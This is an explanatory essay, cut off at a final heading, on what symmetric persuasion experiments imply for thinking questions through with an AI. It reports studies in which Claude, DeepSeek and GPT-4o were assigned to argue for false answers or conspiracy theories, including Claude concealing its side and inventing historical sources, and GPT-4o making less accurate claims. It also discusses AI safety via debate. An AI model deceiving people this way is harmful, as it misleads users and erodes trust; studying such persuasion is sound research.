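# What symmetric persuasion experiments can and cannot show about AI-assisted reflection

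## What do experiments on persuasion have to do with AI-assisted reflection?

AI-assisted reflection is the practice of thinking a question through with an AI system, over many sessions, before settling on a judgment. People mostly use large language models for this, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can converse on almost any subject. A person can ask such a system for evidence, objections, or a second look at her reasoning, and can continue doing so for weeks.

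It is hard to study directly whether AI-assisted reflection tends to lead to true beliefs, because reflection takes a long time and the questions people reflect on seldom have known answers. Bidirectional persuasion experiments provide quicker evidence. Researchers randomly assign a persuader to argue for or against a claim, or for the correct or incorrect answer to a question, and then measure how far listeners' beliefs move. For example, in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot steered people towards either a correct or an incorrect answer, chosen at random, on each question of a ten-question quiz. In several of these experiments, the AI moved beliefs about as far towards false claims as towards true ones, a finding known as symmetric persuasion.

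That finding comes from short exchanges with an AI assigned to persuade. Some readers take it as bad news for AI-assisted reflection. They reason that if an AI can talk people into falsehoods as easily as into truths, a person who thinks with one for weeks will end up wherever it happens to lead her. The argument has some force, but it extends the finding to a much longer and less controlled process.

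### What it would mean for reflection to track the truth

Ines is a hypothetical town councillor who will soon vote on whether to keep adding fluoride to the water. She wants to know whether the town's dose harms children's development, but she has no training in epidemiology, and the two colleagues she trusts most disagree. So she works on the question with an AI system in the evenings. In the first week, it explains what the various studies measured. Later, she tells it her worries, writes down her position, asks it for the weakest point in her reasoning, and revises a paragraph or two. After six weeks, she holds a firm view.

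Even if the view is correct, that does not show that the six weeks did Ines any good. She may have been lucky, or the AI may have leaned that way from the start for reasons unrelated to fluoride. A procedure is truth-tracking if it would have led to a different conclusion had the truth been different. Imagine two worlds that differ only in whether fluoride harms children at that dose, and in any evidence of this in the studies. Ines's reflection tracks the truth if she ends up with the correct belief in each world. If she ends up believing "harmless" in both, her reflection does not track the truth, even though she is right in one of them.

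A procedure can track the truth to different degrees. If it concludes that fluoride is harmful in 80% of the worlds where fluoride harms and in 40% of those where it does not, it tracks the truth loosely. It would not track the truth at all if it reached that conclusion 60% of the time in both cases.

The definition requires a fact for the procedure to track, and there may be no such fact for some of the questions people most want to think over. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) examines the view that a person should value what an idealised version of her would value, and argues that nobody can forever aim to approximate such a self. One difficulty in the essay concerns persuasion. Suppose a novel reliably turns altruists into egoists, yet contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist may call its effect brainwashing before she reads it, but would call it insight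 afterwards. If the only truth about value is what her idealised self would endorse, it is unclear what could settle the matter, because the dispute is over whether the idealisation should include reading the novel.

Carlsmith considers a partial criterion, which he credits to discussion with Carl Shulman, that influence is suspect if it would have worked regardless of its content. An AI that can persuade people of either side of a question looks suspect by this criterion. But people also become attached to whichever town they grew up in, and few would reject that attachment just because they would have felt the same about another town.

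The relevant persuasion experiments use claims known to be true or false, so they apply directly to Ines's beliefs about the effects of fluoride. They apply much less directly to how she should weigh public health against the consent of the people who drink the water, because nobody can label either argument on that question false.

### The inference in premises

Written out, the pessimistic reasoning goes roughly like this:

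1. Reflection with an AI changes a person's mind through the arguments and evidence that the AI puts to her.
2. An AI can supply arguments for either side of a question.
3. Arguments for falsehoods move people about as far as arguments for truths.
4. So her being convinced is poor evidence that she is right.
5. So the endpoint of her reflection depends on the AI and not on the facts.

The experiments supply line 3, which amounts to the claim that the truth advantage is about zero. The truth advantage is the amount by which persuasion towards true claims exceeds persuasion towards false ones, on a stated scale.

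The step from there to line 4 is sound, as an example shows. Suppose the AI argues to Ines that the dose is harmless, and its case would convince 60% of people like her whether or not the dose was harmless. Then the fact that it convinced her is no evidence either way, and an onlooker who gave even odds that the dose was harmless should still give even odds. If the case would convince 60% when the dose was harmless but only 30% when it was not, the same fact would double the odds that the dose was harmless, from 1:1 to 2:1.

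Line 5 does not follow so easily. It needs a further assumption, that the side the AI argues for has nothing to do with the facts. Write *q* for the chance that the AI argues for the true side. Let *p*(T) be the chance that a person who starts undecided ends up on the AI's side when that side is true, and *p*(F) the same chance when it is false. If she always ends up on one side or the other, her chance of being right is

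*q* × *p*(T) + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *p*(F)).

When an experimenter assigns sides by coin toss, *q* is one half, and the person being persuaded ends up right with probability ½ + (*p*(T) − *p*(F))/2, which is one half plus half the truth advantage. Without a truth advantage, she is right half the time, however persuasive the AI is. But if *q* is 0.9 and both persuasion rates are 0.7, she is right 66% of the time even without a truth advantage.

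Symmetric persuasion therefore does not establish that the endpoint is independent of the facts. If it carried over to reflection, it would establish something narrower but still uncomfortable, that all of Ines's reliability comes from the AI's tendency to argue for true things and none from her own scrutiny of its arguments. In the example, her scrutiny even makes her less reliable, because she would be right 90% of the time if she simply adopted whatever the AI argued for.

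Line 1 is also open to doubt. Someone who spends six weeks on a question also reads, looks things up, talks to her colleagues and notices when an argument that seemed strong a few days earlier no longer does. The experiments leave out these activities, among other things, and whether line 1 is true depends heavily on what effect they would have.

### Does truth start with an advantage in argument?

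Some people would have expected a different result in line 3. Among people who discuss AI safety, the best-known statement of the opposite view is the blogger Scott Alexander's *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), which calls logical debate an asymmetric weapon. LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* defines this as a weapon that is inherently more powerful in the hands of one side of a conflict than the other. Violence is symmetric, since a punch lands equally hard whoever throws it. Alexander thinks that rhetoric and engaging documentaries are symmetric too. A health agency can film a moving story about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film an equally moving one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. He thinks logic differs because, done properly, it can prove only true things.

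Alexander limits this advantage to cases where everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, and he grants that this may never happen. His minimum requirements for a potentially productive debate include two people who chose to be there, respect each other and want to find out who is right, with no audience and a phone for checking simple facts. The closest thing he regularly sees is cognitive psychotherapy, where patient and therapist go over the evidence for months and sometimes agree on an experiment, such as asking the patient's boyfriend whether he hates the patient, after first predicting his answer. Even under these conditions, he expects progress to be very slow.

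A persuader who must win a listener over to a randomly assigned side is not doing anything of this kind. By Alexander's standards it is practising rhetoric, and a symmetric result is roughly what his essay would lead one to expect. The experiments count against the cruder idea, which he does not hold, that truth shows through in any exchange of arguments. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), a reading of a later essay of his, considers a more serious worry he came to have, that the asymmetry may sometimes run in the wrong direction.

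A more technical version of the optimistic view comes from research on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue against each other before a human judge, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Its central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though it says that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

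One of their examples shows why lying is supposed to be hard. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number *x*, which the judge cannot count herself. The rules make Alice state the count up to *x*/2 as well, and if her total is false, her figure for at least one of the two halves must also be false. Her opponent, Bob, points to a half that is wrong. Alice has to split that half in turn, Bob points again, and so on until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test for being prime. The judge can therefore catch the lie even if she can only add, subtract and test one number. If *x* has *n* binary digits, the process takes about *n* rounds, while the full count would cover as many as 2ⁿ numbers.

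Irving and colleagues generalise this by an analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. If both sides play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power could settle any question in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

All of this depends on Bob. Without him, the judge doesn't know which of Alice's figures to check and can't tell a well-made false total from a true one. In the proposal, truth has an advantage because an able opponent has a reason to expose errors. In a persuasion experiment with a single persuader, only the listener can play that part, and the listener usually knows less than the AI.

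Even with an opponent present, the advantage may be fragile. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original scheme assumed the honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which soon exceeds what any computer can do as problems get larger. They designed new rules under which the honest side can always succeed with a manageable number of steps, even against a dishonest side that may use exponentially many. The amount of computation an honest debater needs therefore depends partly on the rules of the exchange.

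The human judge is the other weak point, and the scheme's inventors raise this doubt themselves. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may have no argument that will persuade the judge otherwise, because people tend to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits their beliefs rather than whether its logic holds. Psychologists call this belief bias. Irving and colleagues think debate works well when the judge's ability is above some threshold, but they leave open whether humans are above it. They add that one can easily believe debate works for distinguishing photos of cats from photos of dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

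In both versions of the optimistic view, truth has an advantage only under circumstances that Ines may or may not have. Neither version implies that truth has an advantage when a person listens to one AI making one case. Ines can ask the AI to attack its own argument, and she can take its claims to a colleague who disagrees. Whether people do such things when they reflect, and whether it helps them, are empirical questions.

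### Carrying a result from one setting to another

This is a problem of external validity, which is the extent to which a result holds for people, treatments, outcomes and settings other than those studied. Social scientists often discuss it but rarely analyse it formally. *Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) reviewed the experimental studies that the *American Political Science Review* published from 2015 to 2019 and found that only 11% included a formal analysis of external validity in the main text.

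The four elements of their framework are populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. They illustrate it with David Broockman and Joshua Kalla's 2015 field experiment in Miami-Dade County, Florida, in which a doorstep conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. One can ask whether the conversation would work on people who had never agreed to answer a survey (population), whether it would work if a less established organisation recruited the canvassers (treatment), whether it would change anything besides survey answers (outcome), and whether it would work in New York City in 2020 (context).

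We can't answer any of these questions until someone names a target. Egami and Hartman insist on this because no experiment is valid for every purpose, and a completely different experiment should give a different result. For symmetric persuasion, the target is someone like Ines, who has weeks to spend, chose her own question and is free to look things up.

The usual complaints about the persuasion experiments fit the four elements fairly well. The population was paid strangers recruited from online panels. The treatment also differs, because the AI talked with participants briefly and argued for a side that someone else had picked. The outcome was often an answer to a quiz question with a small bonus attached. The context often left participants with nothing to rely on but the conversation. Liu and colleagues, for example, told their quiz takers that they would be excluded for using web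 search or AI tools.

Egami and Hartman distinguish between populations and contexts. If a characteristic varies within the experiment, it raises a question about population, which the existing data can help to answer. For example, some quiz takers are more careful than others, so a researcher can check whether the careful ones resist false arguments more than true ones. A characteristic that is the same throughout the experiment belongs to the context, and the data can't show its effect. If a study forbids searching and everybody obeys, researchers can't find out what searching would have done by reanalyzing the results. They have to run another experiment or defend an assumption about how searching works.

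The same authors separate two goals. One is to generalise the size of an effect, which matters when a decision depends on it. The other is to generalise only the effect's sign (positive or negative), which requires much weaker assumptions.

The distinction between sign and size makes the pessimist's conclusion about symmetric persuasion harder to support. There is fair reason to expect that an AI can move many people towards falsehoods in many settings, which is a claim about sign. But the pessimist also needs the claim that an AI moves people equally far towards truths and falsehoods. This is a claim about size, because it puts the difference between the two effects close to zero, and a difference of zero has no sign to generalise. Concluding that six weeks of reflection would show no truth advantage therefore requires the more demanding kind of generalisation. The optimist can begin with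 only a good reason to expect the difference to be positive for someone like Ines. To reassure her, he also needs the difference to be large enough to matter, because a real advantage of a point or two could leave her little more likely to reach the truth than if she had tossed a coin.

### When a missing feature matters

The many differences between Ines and a quiz taker are not enough to dismiss the experiments. A feature that the experiments lack changes the truth advantage only if it affects true and false persuasion differently. If it makes people harder to persuade of true claims and of false ones by the same amount, the advantage doesn't change.

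Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI arguing for a claim moves people's belief in it by 12 points on a 100-point scale, whether the claim is true or false. We can then change one thing at a time.

| Invented situation | Shift towards true claims | Shift towards false claims | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original experiment | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| People have more at stake and are harder to move | 6 | 6 | 0 |
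| People have come to trust the AI and are easier to move | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| People can check what the AI tells them | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| The AI has weeks in which to select misleading facts | 12 | 16 | −4 |

In the second row, the AI's influence has halved, so a critic could be right that nobody would fall for such arguments with something important at stake. But the people in that row are also harder to inform. Checking reduces persuasion in both directions too, but it helps because it removes two thirds of the shift towards falsehood and only a sixth of the shift towards truth. An uneven effect can also favour the wrong side, as in the last row, where long conversations might help a misleading adviser more than an honest one if the misleading one gains more from having extra material to choose from.

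So any explanation of why people like Ines would be less gullible than quiz takers also has to allow that good arguments can still persuade them. Ideally, someone has measured both their gullibility and their openness to good arguments.

When an experiment finds a small truth advantage to begin with, "by the same amount" could mean by the same number of points or by the same proportion. Suppose the shifts are 12 points towards truth and 9 towards falsehood. If higher stakes halve both shifts, they become 6 and 4.5, so the difference falls from 3 to 1.5 but the ratio stays at four to three. If higher stakes instead take 3 points off each, the shifts become 9 and 6, so the difference stays at 3 but the ratio rises to three to two. A researcher using the difference could therefore report that higher stakes reduced the truth advantage in the first case, and one using the ratio could report that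 they increased it in the second.

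## What happened when AI systems argued for both true and false claims?

Line 3 of the pessimist's argument is that arguments for falsehoods move people about as far as arguments for truths. The support for this comes largely from two sets of experiments, one using a quiz and the other using conspiracy theories that people were unsure about.

Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues reported the quiz study first, in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (May 2025). They reported that an AI was more persuasive than paid humans, towards both right and wrong answers. The paper by Liu and colleagues is a later version of the same work, with a second study and a new title. A co-author's publication list gives it as a preprint and names no journal, but the current text mentions a reviewer's suggestion, so it has probably been through some peer review.

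### A quiz with a persuader in the chat

In February 2025, the team recruited 1,242 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Some were persuaders and the rest were quiz takers. About a fifth of the quiz takers worked alone, two fifths chatted with a human persuader, and two fifths chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. The quiz had ten questions, each with two options. Because the researchers randomly assigned the persuader a side for each question, nearly every quiz taker with a partner got both honest and dishonest advice.

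Some questions were ordinary trivia, such as whether Charles Darwin's ship was called the Beagle. Others, such as whether the Incan or the "Shiamesh" civilisation lacked a written language, paired the right answer with an invented one. The rest were forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. Persuaders knew the right answers to everything except the forecasts. For those, they saw only how the figure being forecast had moved over the previous two weeks, and "truthful" persuasion meant arguing that the trend would continue.

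Quiz takers chatted with their partner for two to three minutes per question, and each sent at least two messages. They knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful". The best quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders earned a £10 bonus on top of a £5 fee. Claude was instructed to hide which side it was on and, if asked, to claim that it was guiding the quiz taker to the right answer. It wrote casually, with occasional typos, but 91% of the people it talked to recognised it as an AI. About half of those who talked to a human also thought their partner was an AI, and they followed their partner's advice about as often as those who guessed correctly.

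One of the published chats shows how little a quiz taker had to go on. The question stated that Luther was the first name of the man who began the Reformation in Germany. His first name was Martin, but Claude had to argue that the statement was true. It told the quiz taker that historical documents called him Luther Martin. The quiz taker asked which documents, and Claude offered a monastery register in Erfurt and some early letters signed "Luther", neither of which would make Luther his first name. The quiz taker was right to ask for the source, but could not look anything up and had at most three minutes.

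Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right. The table shows the results for those who had a persuader. Its first two columns of figures give the compliance rate, the share of questions on which a person's final answer was the one the persuader argued for.

| Persuader | Compliance, right answer argued | Compliance, wrong answer argued | Accuracy, right answer argued | Accuracy, wrong answer argued |
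|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human | 85.1% | 35.4% | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Compared with people working alone, those who heard Claude argue for right answers were more accurate by 12.2 percentage points, and those who heard it argue for wrong answers were less accurate by 15.1 points. Human persuaders raised and lowered accuracy by 7.8 points. Claude was more persuasive than humans in both directions, and its advantage was no greater when it argued for right answers.

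Each persuader's side was chosen at random with equal odds, so averaging their two accuracy figures roughly estimates the advice's overall effect on accuracy. The average is 70.2% with a human persuader, the same as for people working alone, and 68.8% with Claude. People who talked to a persuader were more confident than those working alone, though no more accurate on average. On a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence was 66.5 among those working alone, 75.3 among those with a human persuader and 78.9 among those with Claude. Confident answers were still right more often than hesitant ones.

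The humans were a modest benchmark because they were ordinary Prolific participants, not practised persuaders. Claude's lead over them in compliance was 10.3 points for wrong answers but only 3.5 for right ones, and the smaller lead was no longer statistically significant once Liu and colleagues left out the 12 easiest questions. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later made a harder comparison, between conversational AI and skilled people with strong incentives, and found that the AI was more persuasive. Such comparisons show how strong AI persuasion has become, but not whether it is stronger when it argues for the truth.

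### Why the compliance rates do not show a truth advantage

People gave Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. This gap of about 43 points overstates how much more persuasive Claude was when arguing for the truth, because the compliance rate also counts people who would have given that answer anyway, and most quiz takers knew most of the answers.

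Liu and colleagues scored compliance on the forecasting questions against the two-week trend but accuracy against what actually happened, and the two standards agreed on only 14 of the 18 forecasts. This is why compliance with truthful persuasion and accuracy after it differ in the table. On the other questions, which don't have this complication, Claude's compliance rates were 94.0% for right answers and 40.0% for wrong ones, a gap of 54 points. People working alone got about 80% of these questions right.

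A persuader who typed nothing would persuade nobody, yet about 80% of people would count as complying when it was assigned the right answer and about 20% when it was assigned the wrong one. Its gap would be about 60 points, which is wider than Claude's. A persuader who could talk anyone into anything would score 100% both ways and have no gap.

The useful measure is a persuader's compliance gap minus the silent persuader's. In this quiz, that difference equals the rise in accuracy under truthful persuasion minus the fall under deceptive persuasion, which is the truth advantage in percentage points. For Claude, the rise was about 14 points and the fall about 19, so the truth advantage was about −5. However, people who already get 80% right can gain at most 20 points but can lose 80, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made deceptive persuasion look stronger than truthful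 persuasion. Even so, the compliance gap is no evidence that quiz takers could tell Claude's good arguments from its bad ones.

### A second model and more familiar questions

For Study 2, Liu and colleagues recruited another 559 people, of whom 374 talked with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 and 185 worked alone. The team kept the trivia and invented-option questions but replaced the forecasts with questions about personal finance and conspiracies, because they wanted topics that matter more in everyday life. Half of the twelve conspiracy statements were true, such as the claim that tobacco companies hid evidence that smoking kills. The false half included the claim that the Apollo moon landings were filmed in a Hollywood studio.

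People working alone got 75.3% right. Accuracy was 8.3 points higher (83.6%) when DeepSeek argued for the right answer and 17.5 points lower (57.8%) when it argued for the wrong one. The average of the two DeepSeek figures is 70.7%, below the accuracy of people working alone, yet people paired with DeepSeek were about ten points more confident than those working alone. The main pattern from Study 1 therefore recurred with a different company's model and partly different questions, though the same limit on how far accuracy could rise also applies.

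The comparison with humans is weaker in this study because it had no human persuaders. Liu and colleagues instead compared its results with those of the human persuaders in Study 1, using the two types of question that the studies shared. For wrong answers, DeepSeek's compliance rate was higher than the humans' (34.7% against 28.2%). For right answers, the rates did not differ significantly (91.9% against 89.8%). Participants were not randomly assigned to one study or the other, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

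### Words of extreme certainty

Liu and colleagues also looked for reasons why the AI systems persuaded so well. The most obvious difference was length, with Claude writing about 70 words per question and the human persuaders about 14. Claude also wrote at roughly the reading level of an American eighth-grader (aged 13 or 14), four or five school years above the humans.

The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor, to test which features of the messages could explain Claude's lead of about eight points in overall compliance. When they put all the measured features into one model, only the density of words such as "absolutely", "completely" and "totally", which linguists call maximizers, clearly accounted for part of the lead. It explained about 1.4 of the eight points. Message length may have explained more, but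 that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Humans used hedges like "maybe" and "probably" more often than the AI systems did, but hedging did not predict compliance, so it did not help explain the lead.

If the finding holds up, it suggests how symmetric persuasion might arise, since an AI can say "absolutely" as easily about a wrong answer as about a right one. The finding is tentative, though. The team registered its main comparisons in advance, but this analysis was exploratory. Nobody varied the wording at random, so maximizers may only accompany some other feature that persuades people. The count also ignored context, and its list of eight words left out "definitely", which Claude uses repeatedly in the published example chats. DeepSeek used maximizers even more often than Claude but persuaded people less. Because the analysis pooled right and wrong answers, it cannot show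 whether sounding certain helps false claims more than true ones.

### Conspiracy theories that people were unsure about

The quiz takers' head start makes their results hard to interpret. A later set of experiments, reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), largely avoids that problem. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75. The average starting belief in Study 1 was 55, so belief had nearly as much room to rise as to fall.

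This choice also avoided comparing firm believers with firm sceptics, who differ in many ways besides their beliefs. It makes the participants a little more like Ines, who also starts out undecided.

A random draw then decided whether GPT-4o, a model made by OpenAI, would argue for or against the theory. The participant could send up to ten messages and afterwards rated the same theory again. Unlike the quiz takers, each person heard only one side before this second rating. Those who had heard the case for a conspiracy then had a corrective conversation. Study 1 had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Study 2 repeated the experiment with 814 people and the standard version. The AI was allowed to lie in both studies.

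| Version of GPT-4o | Side it argued | Average change in belief | Average accuracy score of its claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed (Study 1) | For the conspiracy | +13.7 | 70 |
| Safeguards removed (Study 1) | Against it | −12.1 | 79 |
| Standard (Study 2) | For the conspiracy | +11.9 | 77 |
| Standard (Study 2) | Against it | −12.9 | 89 |

Arguments for conspiracies had a slightly larger effect in Study 1 and arguments against them had a slightly larger effect in Study 2, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI's safeguards made no detectable difference. The standard model argued for conspiracies just as readily and about as effectively.

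The last column comes from a separate AI system with web access, which scored each factual claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). In both studies, GPT-4o made less accurate claims when it argued for a conspiracy. In Study 1, about 20% of its claims for conspiracies scored below 40, compared with 10% of its claims against them. If people had weighed the evidence well, we would expect the less accurate claims to persuade them less, but on average they didn't. Because an AI assigned the scores, the exact figures may be off, but the difference was clear in both studies.

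Costello and colleagues reproduce one conversation from Study 1 in full. The participant was unsure whether the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. The AI described supposed classified documents and laboratory tests that had found metals in the air. The participant's belief rose from 49 to 99, and by the end they were calling on everyone to stand up and demand change. The average shift was 13.7 points, so this 50-point change was not typical.

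The effects also varied by topic. In Study 1, arguments about COVID-19 conspiracies raised belief by 20.5 points or lowered it by 17.5. Arguments about the theory that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job raised belief by 19.2 points or lowered it by 26.0. For theories about rigged American elections, the increase was 13.6 points and the decrease was 5.6, which could easily be due to chance. Some topics had only a few dozen participants, so it would be rash to conclude that truth has an advantage on one topic and falsehood on another. Hearing a case for one conspiracy theory also somewhat raised belief in others that the AI had never mentioned, and hearing a case against one somewhat lowered it.

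### Does "conspiracy" mean "false"?

Unlike the quiz, the conspiracy experiments had no answer key. Participants chose their own theories, and Costello and colleagues treat "conspiracy" as a stand-in for poorly supported claims. They accept that some conspiracy theories are true, as the six true statements in Liu and colleagues' second study illustrate. If a participant picked a true theory, the AI that argued for it was moving that person towards the truth, but the results count this as persuasion towards a falsehood.

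Suppose that a share *m* of the chosen theories were true, and that the size of a shift depended only on whether the AI was arguing for the true side. The measured truth advantage would then be the real one multiplied by 1 − 2*m*. If a tenth of the theories were true, a real advantage of 5 points would be measured as 4. Mislabelling of this kind could make a modest advantage harder to detect, but it could reduce a large one to almost zero only if close to half of the theories were true.

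A second difficulty is that every claim on the "false" side of the conspiracy studies was also a story about a secret plot. Such stories may attract people or put them off for reasons unrelated to whether they are true. The quiz helps here because its wrong answers had no common theme. It would be quite a coincidence if the appeal of secret plots had exactly cancelled a real truth advantage in the conspiracy studies while some unrelated feature hid one in the quiz. Still, neither the conspiracy studies nor the quiz alone rules out a hidden truth advantage.

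### The AI that argued for conspiracies got better ratings

Costello and colleagues also asked participants what they thought of the AI. In Study 1, people who had heard it argue for a conspiracy rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.84 among people who had heard it argue against one. They also felt they had learned more new information (6.15 versus 5.14 out of 10) and found the AI more collaborative. The two groups thought it was about equally unbiased.

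Trust in AI rose more after the AI argued for a conspiracy (0.51 points on a seven-point scale) than after it argued against one (0.37 points). The same general pattern appeared in Study 2 with the standard model.

These ratings matter for longer reflection because someone like Ines has to decide each evening whether the AI is worth listening to. If she judges by how strong its arguments seem and how much she appears to be learning, these results suggest she could favour a misleading adviser over an honest one. The gap in trust was small, though, and the ratings may reflect agreement more than falsehood. Participants had picked theories they found partly believable. As Costello and colleagues point out, an AI that argued against such a theory was challenging their judgment, while one that argued for it was supporting them. The case for a conspiracy may also have contained more surprises.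 An honest adviser who agreed with Ines and told her something new might get equally good ratings.

### People expect truth to persuade better than it does

Most people would probably not have predicted these results. In *Why Don't People Lie More?* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025), a paper accepted by *The Economic Journal*, 1,011 Americans read about everyday conversations and judged whether the listener would believe the speaker. In one, a car seller tells a buyer that no dog has ever travelled in the car. Respondents thought the buyer would believe this 46% of the time if it was true but only 27% of the time if it was a lie, even though the seller's words were the same. They expected a similar advantage for the truth when a guest praised a dinner or a friend praised an essay.

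The survey could not show whether they were right, so the researchers tested the belief in the laboratory. A hundred students each recorded two 30-second videos, one describing a real news story from *The New York Times* and one describing a story the student had made up. For each video, the student could earn $10 by convincing a viewer that the story was real. The speakers expected viewers to believe 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones. Viewers believed 56% of the true videos and 52% of the false ones. The speakers' estimate for the false videos was about right, but they expected the true videos to have a 16-point advantage, and the actual advantage was 4 points.

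Speakers who expected their true video to do well tended to be somewhat right, but speakers' expectations for their false videos were unrelated to how viewers responded.

So near-symmetry is not unique to AI. But the videos test something narrower than the quiz or the conspiracy chats. Viewers had to judge whether a stranger was making something up, not weigh the case for a conclusion, and they could not ask the speaker questions. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia also note that inventing a story on the spot is hard, which may have led speakers to expect their lies to sound less convincing than the truth.

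The mistaken belief still affected what people chose to say. In a further experiment, 276 students chose whether to describe a real news story or invent one. When inventing a story paid twice as much and they were paid whether or not anyone believed them, about four in five lied. When they were paid only if a viewer believed them, a third did. Aversion to lying cannot easily explain the difference, because lying was equally dishonest in both cases. Many seem to have told the truth because they thought it was more likely to be believed.

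In the formula given earlier, *q* is the chance that the persuader argues for the true side. When these students needed viewers to believe them, *q* was about two thirds, even though a successful lie paid double. In the quiz, the researchers set *q* at one half, and Claude could not choose which side to argue.

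## How equal were the effects, and when did truth do better?

Persuasion is symmetric if it moves people as far towards falsehood as towards truth, but whether it does can depend on how one measures the distance. The three main accuracy figures from the quiz that Liu and colleagues ran support three different verdicts, depending on the measure. Accuracy was 70.2% for people working alone, 82.4% for people who heard Claude argue for right answers and 55.1% for people who heard it argue for wrong ones.

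### Three scales for one quiz

In percentage points, falsehood did slightly better, with a fall of 15.1 against a rise of 12.2.

Accuracy had much less room to rise than to fall. People answering alone were wrong 29.8% of the time, so honest advice could raise accuracy by at most 29.8 percentage points, while dishonest advice could lower it by up to 70.2. Claude's honest advice produced 41% of the possible gain, and its dishonest advice produced 22% of the possible loss. By this measure, honest advice was nearly twice as effective.

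A third scale uses odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. People working alone had odds of about 2.4 to 1. Claude's honest arguments roughly doubled the odds, to 4.7 to 1, and its dishonest arguments roughly halved them, to 1.2 to 1. Statisticians usually take the logarithm of the odds so that doubling and halving count as equal steps in opposite directions. In log-odds, Claude's effects were +0.69 and −0.65, nearly equal in size.

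The table gives the same calculations for the other persuaders. In each cell, the first figure is for right answers and the second for wrong ones.

| Persuader | Change in points | Share of available room | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +12.2 / −15.1 | 41% / 22% | +0.69 / −0.65 |
| DeepSeek v3 | +8.3 / −17.5 | 34% / 23% | +0.51 / −0.80 |
| Human | +7.8 / −7.8 | 26% / 11% | +0.41 / −0.35 |

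Liu and colleagues report the changes in points. The last two columns are calculated from their group averages, which mix easy and hard questions, so small differences there mean little. The team also fitted a log-odds model to individual answers, but they report only the total difference between honest and dishonest advice (1.53 for Claude, 0.91 for humans), not the separate effect of each.

DeepSeek was more persuasive with falsehoods when the effect is measured in percentage points or log-odds, but more persuasive with truths when it is measured as a share of the room for change. Which measure is right depends on the purpose of the comparison. Percentage points count the extra right and wrong answers, which matter most to people affected by those answers. Log-odds come closer to measuring how much weight people gave to what the persuader said. If people had trusted Claude equally whichever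 side it took, we would expect their odds of answering correctly to double or halve depending on the side, and on average that is roughly what happened.

The share of room seems to favor truth most, but it compares people who would have been wrong with people who would have been right, and these groups differ in more than the side Claude had to argue. Hesitant quiz answers were wrong more often, so the people who would have been wrong were probably less sure of themselves and easier to move, whatever the quality of the argument.

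Liu and colleagues recommend using questions that people get right about half the time, so that accuracy has equal room to rise or fall. In one preregistered check, they partly corrected for unequal room by dropping from the analysis the 12 questions that more than 90% of people got right alone. On the remaining questions, Claude's honest arguments raised accuracy by 15.3 points and its dishonest ones lowered it by 10.9. The truth advantage went from about −3 points to about +4.

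Claude could mislead people even on the 12 dropped questions, which nearly everyone could answer alone. If every question came up equally often, the compliance rates with and without these 12 imply that roughly 30% of people gave the wrong answer to them when Claude argued for it. Fewer than 10% did so without Claude.

### The largest changes of mind

The conspiracy experiments gave belief nearly as much room to rise as to fall. In Study 1, Costello and colleagues found average shifts of 13.7 points towards a theory and 12.1 points away from one, which are about 30% and 22% of the room available in each direction. Measuring shifts as a share of the available room made truth look better in the quiz, but here it slightly favours falsehood. The difference in points could be chance.

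An average doesn't show how far each person moved, however. When the AI argued against a conspiracy theory, 16% of people shifted by 40 points or more, compared with 8% when it argued for one. Shifts of 10 or 20 points were more common when it argued for a theory. Costello and colleagues interpret this to mean that the case for a conspiracy persuaded many people that it might have some truth to it, while the case against persuaded fewer people but led them to give it up more completely.

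The 16% who made big moves away from a theory each moved at least 40 points, so they must account for at least 6.4 of the 12.1 points in the average fall. The 8% who made big moves towards one may account for as little as 3.2 of the 13.7 points in the average rise. Equal averages can therefore have different consequences. If Ines will vote against fluoride only when she is nearly sure that it does harm, many small nudges towards suspicion would not change her vote, but one large change of mind could.

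There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The researchers examined the tails only after seeing the data. Starting beliefs also limit how far people can move in each direction, since someone who starts at 70 can fall by 40 points but cannot rise by 40. The average starting belief was slightly above the midpoint, so more people probably had room for a large fall than for a large rise, which could explain part of the gap. Costello and colleagues suggest only that truth may have an advantage in lasting or consequential changes of belief, and they call for more research.

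### Choosing questions by how sure people were

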